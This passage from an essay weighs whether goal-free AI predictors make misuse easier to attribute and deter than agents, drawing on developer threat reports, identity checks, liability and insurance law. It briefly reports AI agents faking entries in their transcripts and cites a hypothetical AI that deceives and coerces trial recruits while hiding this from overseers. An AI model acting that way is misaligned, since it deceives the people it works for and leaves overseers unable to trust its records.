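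Stolen access is worse because it points to somebody else. A program usually queries a hosted model with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic lists "cover" among the things criminals gain by stealing one, because their activity appears to come from the key's owner. In one case, attackers used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. An investigator who stopped at the account would wrongly blame the key's owner, as the Post Office wrongly blamed its sub-postmasters.

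Open models and resold API access are now part of ordinary cybercrime. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about them on 24 November 2026 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers have paired widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC was mainly concerned with cost and speed, but both kinds of access also make the attacker harder to identify.

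### How sure is sure enough?

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, two scholars of cyber conflict, argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree, and that people are wrong to treat it as a problem investigators either solve or fail to solve. Investigators reduce their uncertainty by working out how an attack was done, what it was part of, and who was behind it and why. Their progress depends on their skill, the time and money they spend, and the attacker's mistakes. How much certainty they need depends on what they want to do with the answer.

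A developer can ban an account on a strong suspicion, whereas a court needs more. Suppose the investigators at the trout farm are 90% sure that the poisoner used a certain predictor. If that is right, they are 90% sure which account sent the query, and if that is right too, they are 90% sure that the account's owner typed it. Their confidence in the whole chain is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

On this evidence alone, the farm might win a civil claim, which only has to be more likely true than not, but a criminal prosecution would fail. If there is an even chance that someone had stolen the account, the last figure drops to 0.5 and the total to about 40%, so the civil claim would fail too.

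A very sophisticated attack used to suggest a well-funded state, but Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible, because individuals using AI now run campaigns that recently needed skilled teams. The software used in an attack may not identify the attacker either. Martin reports that the FBI has seen both criminals and state-sponsored groups using Artex, the hacking software that the NCSC considers predominant. A predictor could also make sophistication misleading without taking any action, since an amateur who asks it good questions may leave a crime scene that looks like a chemist's work.

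### Whom the developers have identified

Anthropic's investigators try to work out who is behind misuse "where the evidence allows", according to its *Threat Intelligence*. The results vary considerably across the cases in its 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

| Activity | Whom Anthropic identified | How firmly | What happened besides a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing companies' data and demanding payment | Operators known by online aliases | "Suspected" affiliates of a criminal group, ShinyHunters | Anthropic contacted authorities, other companies and victims. |
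| Attempts to hack about fifty organisations | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them university students | "Likely" living in the city of Changsha | Anthropic added monitoring. |
| Running about 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Traced to the agency, but not to the customers who paid it | Anthropic acted before the sites had much of an audience. |
| Copying Claude's abilities to train other models | The Chinese company Alibaba | High confidence | Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. |
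| Giving virologists hidden access to Claude | The developers of the platform, whom Anthropic does not name | No level of confidence stated | Partners took down relay networks, and Anthropic told the authorities. |

Anthropic was most confident in its identification of a large company. Companies have staff, premises and products that investigators can compare with the logs, and they often have assets that a court could seize. Investigators know most individuals only by their aliases. Anthropic knew a good deal about the Changsha group, including that one member was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, but the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

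Bans did not always last. The people behind the virology platform regained access within days, and within weeks they were using new subscriptions under new identities. The ban counts that developers publish also don't show how many people were involved, because some people hold many accounts and others share one. Anthropic, for example, banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which could represent more or fewer than 832 people.

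OpenAI also hedges its attributions. The June edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam that was "likely" from Cambodia, spam "apparently" from the Philippines and influence attempts "potentially linked" with Russia and Iran. The October edition reports that an operation of likely Russian origin had returned after a ban and was writing prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, so each company may hold only part of the evidence.

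A more recent case shows that an investigation can reach real people and still miss those responsible. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian campaign in Latin America that worked through a sham research centre. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators controlled the centre through an invented identity and that its local researchers apparently did not know whom they worked for.

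Anthropic reports no arrests in its hacking cases, though some may follow, since arrests can take years. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so they don't show how often its investigators identify the people behind more ordinary misuse.

### Naming North Korea

Governments have more investigative power than AI companies, but they face the same last step of identifying who was responsible. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That weekend, the FBI said North Korea "was responsible" and attributed the theft to a campaign it calls TraderTraitor (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). Binance's chief executive said the attackers had destroyed some of their tools and traces as they went.

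Naming the group was useful. The FBI published the cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen money and asked other companies to block them. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that about $3 billion was frozen within days. Binance, the victim, initially bore the cost by replacing the stolen coins from its reserves.

None of this led to a trial. The FBI had already blamed the same group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026. In 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over earlier attacks, including the Sony Pictures hack, but North Korea has not handed him over. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen money to Chinese launderers, who then bear the risk of being traced. The people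 investigators can trace most easily may therefore not be the thieves.

Rid and Buchanan's point applies here. The FBI was sure enough to ask an industry to block payments, and it did not need any hacker's name to do so. But holding an operator criminally responsible requires a name, enough evidence to convict, and a defendant in the courtroom.

### What the absence of goals changes

A predictor without goals is no easier to trace to its user than an agent. The identifying information comes from sign-up forms, payments and network records, which a developer collects in the same way for both kinds of AI. If the operator uses an open-weight model of either kind, the developer collects none of this information.

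The operator of a predictor is in some respects harder to trace than the operator of an agent. The hacking agents that the NCSC describes are noisy and fairly easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. When such an agent runs on a hosted model, the developer may also see its commands and the names of its targets. The trout poisoner asks only one question, which looks like one an angler would ask. A long conversation can also reveal who someone is. Anthropic learned from information a toxin researcher had shared with Claude that the researcher belonged to a state-supported programme. A bare statement typed into a predictor contains much less information about the person who typed it.

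The predictor's records would be more reliable than an agent's. OpenAI's agents learned to fake entries in their transcripts before the Hugging Face attack, and a predictor with no goals would have no reason to do this. But faked entries mainly obscure what an agent did. The name on the account is in the developer's billing system, where an agent normally couldn't change it.

A predictor's operator also still has to get the harm done, and for a physical crime such as poisoning trout, this may leave footprints and witnesses. Such evidence helps the police, but this benefit shrinks if the operator puts the predictor in a scaffold, and an online crime may leave no physical evidence near the victim. A small chance of being caught also weakens deterrence, even when the operator is clearly to blame.

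### Checking users and buyers of computing power

The most obvious remedy is to make people prove their identity before they can use a hosted model. Anthropic can require identity verification when it detects signs of resale, or of use from countries it does not serve, such as China, Russia and Iran, and can ban accounts that fail. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before giving them access to some of its advanced models through its API.

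Such a check identifies the person who opened the account, but not someone who later steals or borrows it, and it does not cover open-weight models. Criminals can also defeat the checks. One group in Anthropic's report got past automated identity verification on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and kept the verified accounts for later use.

Identity checks are most useful when investigators have other evidence. Suppose 20,000 people asked a predictor about weedkillers and trout in the year before the poisoning, and the developer had verified all their identities. The list of names would be of little use by itself, because at least 19,999 of those people would be innocent. If 30 of them live within an hour's drive of the farm, the police can investigate them all, but they would be questioning at least 29 innocent people about what they had asked the predictor.

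The loss of privacy is therefore considerable, even if nothing leaks. If something does leak, a thief would have people's names alongside their questions about illness, debt or divorce. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report, working alone with AI, combined tens of millions of rows of stolen data, including national health identifiers, into a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement. Verifying only suspicious accounts would expose fewer people, but a poisoner who asks one ordinary question would not look suspicious.

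Checks also achieve little if the developer keeps no record of what a verified customer asked. Some services promise not to retain queries, which protects honest businesses and their clients. The virology platform used such a service to hide its users' requests. A developer has to weigh that protection against the ability to investigate later.

For open-weight models, the nearest equivalent is to check who buys computing power. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train certain powerful models. The rule was still a proposal in 2025. It would reveal who rented a large number of chips, but not what they asked the model. The loss of privacy could be fairly small if the checks applied only to large purchases, which few private individuals make.

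The same limit would leave most single queries undetected. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that the most capable models need specialised hardware but that the least demanding run on an ordinary laptop. People can also buy their own chips or rent them abroad. Checks on computing power are therefore better suited to catching someone who runs hundreds of agents for weeks than someone who asks a predictor one question. Rescorla thinks preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, since they can turn to open models, and recommends concentrating on stopping the harm at a later stage. For the trout farm, that might mean better locks or controls on the sale of certain weedkillers.

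### Trusted access

Developers can instead reserve their most dangerous capabilities for people they have vetted. Anthropic argues that this is the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities, because a filter can't reliably infer a person's intent from the question alone. Two of its cases involved researchers redesigning venoms and toxins, which could lead to new painkillers or new poisons. Anthropic's filter let most of this work through by design.

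Under trusted access, a developer identifies the user, their institution and their stated purpose before answering any questions. This would let a predictor's developer tell a verified water company which weedkiller is deadliest to trout without telling an unknown user. Anthropic already uses trusted access for its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. It has seen no attempts to copy the abilities of Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although it caught seven Chinese developers copying the abilities of its public models.

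A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic has also seen groups try to reach restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes, so users' accounts still need protection after the users have been vetted.

Knowing who someone is may not settle whether to trust them. The virology platform served scientists with genuine credentials, some at military institutions, but Anthropic still considered the work dangerous. One project aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. People who fail the vetting can also use other models. The platform's developers used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and a bird flu researcher worked with older, weaker versions of Claude that had fewer safeguards.

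Applicants give up some privacy by telling the developer about their employer and perhaps about unpublished research. Students, independent researchers and scientists in countries the developer does not serve may get no access. When the group of trusted users is smaller, it is easier to trace a misuse to one of them, but the developer also turns away a larger number of honest people.

### A registry that leaves out predictors

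Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a registry for AI agents in a bill called the AI AGENT Act. According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, the Federal Trade Commission would certify independent bodies to vet the companies that provide agents. A registered provider would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity and let the operator grant or withdraw permission for the agent to act. Users of online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have the right to choose at least one provider that meets the standards.

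If a registered agent bought weedkiller on a large shopping site, investigators could ask the agent's provider who had sent it. The registry would miss agents from unregistered providers, including agents that people build at home from open-weight models, and the people with the most reason to hide would presumably not register. The FTC could remove a provider from the registry for breaking the rules, but could not forbid platforms from dealing with unregistered providers.

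The draft bill includes some privacy protections. According to the summary by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act*, agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, and providers could make only limited commercial use of user data. An agent would have to make clear to websites that it has valid authorisation. The summary does not say that websites would learn the user's name, so people might still be able to use websites under a pseudonym. But the provider would know both who the user is and what the agent does, often with access to email and credit cards, which would make the provider a tempting target for thieves.

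Warner released the bill as a discussion draft in June 2026 to gather comments before introducing a formal version. That version would face the same January deadline as the Hawley-Murphy bill.

The bill covers systems that act on a user's behalf, so it would not cover a plain predictor. If the trout poisoner had used a registered agent to choose and buy the weedkiller, the agent's provider would have had a name on file. Someone who asked a predictor which weedkiller to use, then bought it in a shop with cash, would not appear in the registry.

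## Does clear responsibility deter misuse?

Premise 6 of the argument for predictors is that operators are deterred by knowing they will have to answer for what they do. Even if a predictor leaves better evidence than an AI agent would, deterrence also depends on whether investigators find the operator, how large the penalty is, and what the operator hopes to gain. For example, a trout poisoner who expects to escape detection has little reason to care how strong the evidence in court would be.

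### The expected sanction

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, set out the standard economic model. People commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Becker used a single probability of conviction, but for AI misuse it helps to split this in two:

expected sanction = P(found) × P(liable if found) × sanction

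If a person cares only about the average outcome, the law deters them when the expected sanction is greater than the gain.

Using a predictor instead of an agent can at most make it more likely that an operator, once found, is held responsible. It doesn't make the operator easier to find or change the penalty. Sometimes it won't make the operator's responsibility easier to prove either, because an order to an agent to do harm can be stronger evidence than a question to a predictor.

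Suppose an operator could gain $600,000 from a crime that carries a $2 million sanction, and a predictor's log would raise the chance of liability from 0.4 to 0.9.

| Share of offenders found | Expected sanction without the log | Expected sanction with the log | Does the log deter the crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $480,000 | $1,080,000 | Yes |
| 5% | $40,000 | $90,000 | No |

The log multiplies the expected sanction by 2.25 in both rows, but in the second row the gain from the crime is still larger than the expected sanction. With the log, the law deters this operator if investigators find more than a third of offenders, compared with more than three quarters without it. The log therefore makes a difference only when investigators find between a third and three quarters of offenders.

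This assumes that investigators find the same share of offenders either way. If the operator of a predictor is harder to trace, and the share falls from 60% to 30%, the expected sanction with the log is $540,000, which is more than the $480,000 without it but still less than the gain.

### Certainty and severity

A legislature could try to make up for a low chance of detection with a heavier penalty. If investigators find 5% of offenders and courts hold 90% of those liable, the sanction would have to exceed $13.3 million to deter a $600,000 crime. Becker showed that combining a low chance of conviction with a heavy fine would be the cheapest policy if offenders were indifferent to risk, because police and courts cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. But he noted that judges commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. In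 his model, this means offenders on balance like taking risks.

Later research mostly supports the judges. Nagin's review *Deterrence* describes several studies in which harsher penalties had little effect. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18 and move to the adult courts, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, sent felons who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer, but it had no apparent deterrent effect. California's "three strikes" law reduced arrests among people with two strikes by about 20%, but its prison terms of 25 years or more probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented.

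More police consistently reduced crime. During terrorism alerts in Washington, police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by about half, and crime fell significantly. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail led many people to pay.

Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment.

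A predictor's log would make punishment more certain, but mainly by raising the chance of conviction after an arrest, and researchers know little about how much that deters anyone. Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities, including those of arrest, prosecution and conviction. The research on deterrence is almost entirely about arrest. Nagin also thinks police deter crime mostly by being visible before it happens, and that better investigations probably do little to raise the chance of an arrest.

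Most of these studies concern ordinary crime, so they may not apply well to misuse of AI. When German forces arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud rose less. People who misuse AI from a desk may be more like fraudsters than robbers, so police patrols may deter them less.

Deterrence also depends on what people believe. Logs will not deter an operator who doesn't know that the developer keeps them. The Missouri student who asked ChatGPT for advice after damaging 17 vehicles presumably did not expect the police to read the conversation.

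### When the operator cannot pay

A $13.3 million fine means little to somebody who owns $50,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they own. Such people take too little care and take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

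In symbols, society would like each person to choose the level of care x that minimises x + p(x)h, where x is also the cost of that care, p(x) is the probability of harm and h is the size of the harm. A person with assets y who is liable for any harm instead minimises:

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

The chemical company from the earlier example can cut the risk of a $50 million leak from 2% to 0.5% by building a $400,000 wall. Whether it does so may depend on what it owns and which liability rule applies.

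| Company's assets | What the wall saves the company under strict liability | What the wall saves the company under negligence | Does the company build the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes, under either rule |
| $25 million | $375,000 | $500,000 | Only under negligence |
| $10 million | $150,000 | $200,000 | No |

Under negligence, a company that builds the wall owes nothing even if the tank leaks, so building it removes the company's entire 2% chance of losing its assets. Under strict liability, the company would still have to pay for a leak, so the wall reduces that chance by only 1.5 percentage points. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence. This slightly favours predictors, because their operators would normally face negligence claims, whereas some proposals would make whoever runs an agent strictly liable.

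Neither rule does much to deter a catastrophe, because no one can pay more than they have. Suppose an action has a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. The expected payment is only $20 million for a company with $10 billion, and $100 for a person with $50,000. Perfect evidence against them would not raise either figure.

Prison can deter people who have no money, and Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies. But a prison term can't last longer than the offender's life, so someone who already faces life in prison for killing ten people has little more to fear from killing ten thousand.

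### Careless firms, criminals, ideologues and states

Premise 6 is most plausible for a careless firm with substantial assets. Such a firm usually has an address, expects to stay in business and doesn't want to cause harm. If its managers know that a predictor's answer of 2% may appear in court, they have a good reason to build the wall. They also have a reason not to ask the predictor, which weakens the deterrent effect unless courts penalise firms for failing to ask.

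Criminals may weigh risks too, but they can make themselves harder to find, for example by using stolen accounts or running an open-weight model at home. For them, the 5% row of the first table is probably more realistic than the 60% row. A predictor's log would mostly deter people who use their own accounts and know that the developer keeps records.

An ideologue may want something so much that no fine or prison term would deter them. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible and expects to die in the attack has almost no punishment to fear, however good the evidence is. If the attacker wants public credit, a higher chance of being identified even makes the attack more attractive. The threat of punishment might still deter a supplier or a friend who would otherwise help.

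This kind of deterrence has little effect on states. Weil (2024) observes in *The limits of liability* that the law shields many governments from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. It may also be hard to enforce a judgment against a foreign company without substantial assets in the victim's country. One state can deter another with sanctions or retaliation, but it must know which state was responsible, and a log of what one operator knew may do little to establish that.

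### Punitive damages for near misses

If nobody could pay for a catastrophe afterwards, a court could make whoever is liable for a smaller harm also pay for the risk of the larger one. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes doing this with punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss.

Weil imagines an AI system that is recruiting people for a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom loses $100,000, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is:

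0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation. Weil thinks companies would change their behaviour because they expected such awards, so legislatures should settle the rule before any case arises.

Weil acknowledges several obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation, which here would be 200. The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. The estimates from LawZero's guardrail might help, but the jury would have to decide whether to trust them.

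The scheme also depends on near misses. If the system had only a 10% chance of causing a lawsuit like this one, the expected punitive award would be $200 million, a tenth of the expected cost of the catastrophe. For the two to be equal, the court would have to award $20 billion, which might bankrupt the company. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that companies might try to eliminate the warning signs without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore base the damages on how closely the smaller harm is tied to the larger risk.

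Damages for near misses suit careless companies better than malicious operators. A malicious operator who tries to make a toxin and fails may already be guilty of a crime, and probably couldn't pay $2 billion in damages.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can charge for a risk before anything goes wrong. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone who owns $100,000 and has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected payment is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which gives the person a stronger reason to consider whether the activity is worthwhile.

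Insurance can also encourage care. A precaution that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to this person without insurance, but would take $500 off the premium. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the person took the precaution. Otherwise the premium stays the same, and insurance may make the person less careful because they have less to lose from an accident. An insurer could use a predictor's log to see which hazards a company asked about and what it did next.

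Weil suggests that AI developers should have to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. Developers could not deploy a model unless they persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover the risk themselves. Weil opposes a liability cap like the one the Price-Anderson Act sets for nuclear power, because AI companies would then not bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

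Compulsory insurance would do little about deliberate misuse. Insurers generally don't cover harm the policyholder intended, and an anonymous operator would not buy a policy.

### How insurers have treated AI

Compulsory insurance also requires willing insurers, and many have been trying to avoid AI risk. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, summarising a Financial Times report from late 2025, says that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Berkley's proposal would exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI.

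In 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", according to Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also asked to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that state regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that insurers are now regulating AI "by withdrawal", since many businesses can't undertake activities without insurance for them.

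Insurers have only partly withdrawn from covering AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies, and most businesses had not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

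Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. If this works, it would meet Shavell's condition for agents, because the insurer could observe care.

An insurance exclusion can make a wealthy firm more careful, because the firm must pay for any harm itself. A firm with few assets has little more to lose than it did when insured, and its victims may go unpaid. The wording of an exclusion could also affect whether it applies to predictors. An exclusion for generative AI may not apply to a predictor that returns only a number, but it might apply to a written explanation from LawZero's Explainer. Berkley's exclusion would apply to both.

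### Prevention before the event

Safety rules can work even on people who have nothing to lose, if someone enforces them before any harm occurs. Shavell notes that the value of such rules depends on how much the regulator knows. Weil is pessimistic about regulators' knowledge in the case of advanced AI, because nobody yet knows which rules would make an arbitrarily capable system safe.

A government can also reward precautions. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes a California bill, SB 813, under which private organisations would audit AI developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. But the auditors would need customers, so they might compete by being lenient, and the least responsible developers might not apply.

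Ways to prevent misuse of a predictor include guardrails, vetting users and controlling dangerous materials. A guardrail that withholds an answer about a toxin can stop a thief, an ideologue or a foreign agent without anyone knowing who they are. It is more like Nagin's visible police officer than an investigator, but it fails if the person can get the same answer from an open-weight model.

### A homeowner with a predictor and a firm with an agent

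The argument for predictors depends on people being more careful when they choose each act themselves. But a firm that runs an agent may take more care, because it has to pay for the agent's mistakes.

Suppose a lawn-care firm's agent handles 10,000 lawns a year, and each job has a 0.1% chance of killing $1,000 worth of fish in a pond. If the firm is strictly liable, it can expect to pay for ten such accidents a year, or $10,000. A system that checks maps for ponds costs $2,000 a year and prevents half of the accidents. This saves the firm $5,000 in damages, so it buys the system.

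A homeowner who sprays one lawn with the same risk has an expected liability of $1. A five-minute map check would reduce that by 50 cents, so it is hardly worth doing. The firm has the same incentive for each lawn, but it can spread the cost of a precaution over all of them, at 20 cents each. It will also see several dead ponds a year and can learn from them, while most homeowners will never see one. If fish die, the neighbours can also identify the firm from the van they saw outside.

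A predictor narrows this difference by making one precaution very easy. The homeowner can ask it about the fish in a few seconds, if they think to.

Much of the firm's advantage comes from its size and wealth, which it would keep if it used a predictor instead of an agent. A student who runs an agent at home has neither. A firm can also avoid liability by running its agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

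The liability rule also affects how much care a firm takes. Weil argues that only strict liability encourages companies to look for new ways to reduce risk, because negligence requires only established precautions. A wealthy firm that is strictly liable for its agent therefore has a reason to go beyond what a court would call reasonable care. A firm with few assets may take more care under negligence than under strict liability, as the wall example shows.

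Making the operator clearly responsible can also weaken deterrence for the developer. Haykel notes that in 33 American states, injured people recover nothing if they are more than half to blame for their injury, and that in some of these states half is enough. Four other states and the District of Columbia bar recovery if the person is even slightly at fault. Someone who is injured after choosing to act on a predictor's mistaken answer may look more to blame than someone whose agent made the choice. The predictor's developer would then be more likely to pay nothing, and would have less reason to prevent further errors.

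People who use a predictor may hold back from misuse partly for reasons unrelated to liability. In the die-roll experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people were far more honest when they reported the rolls themselves than when they set a goal for a machine. Discomfort at doing wrong personally might likewise stop an ordinary homeowner from spraying beside a pond after reading an answer of 0.4, even with no chance of a lawsuit, but it would not stop a homeowner who wants the fish to die.
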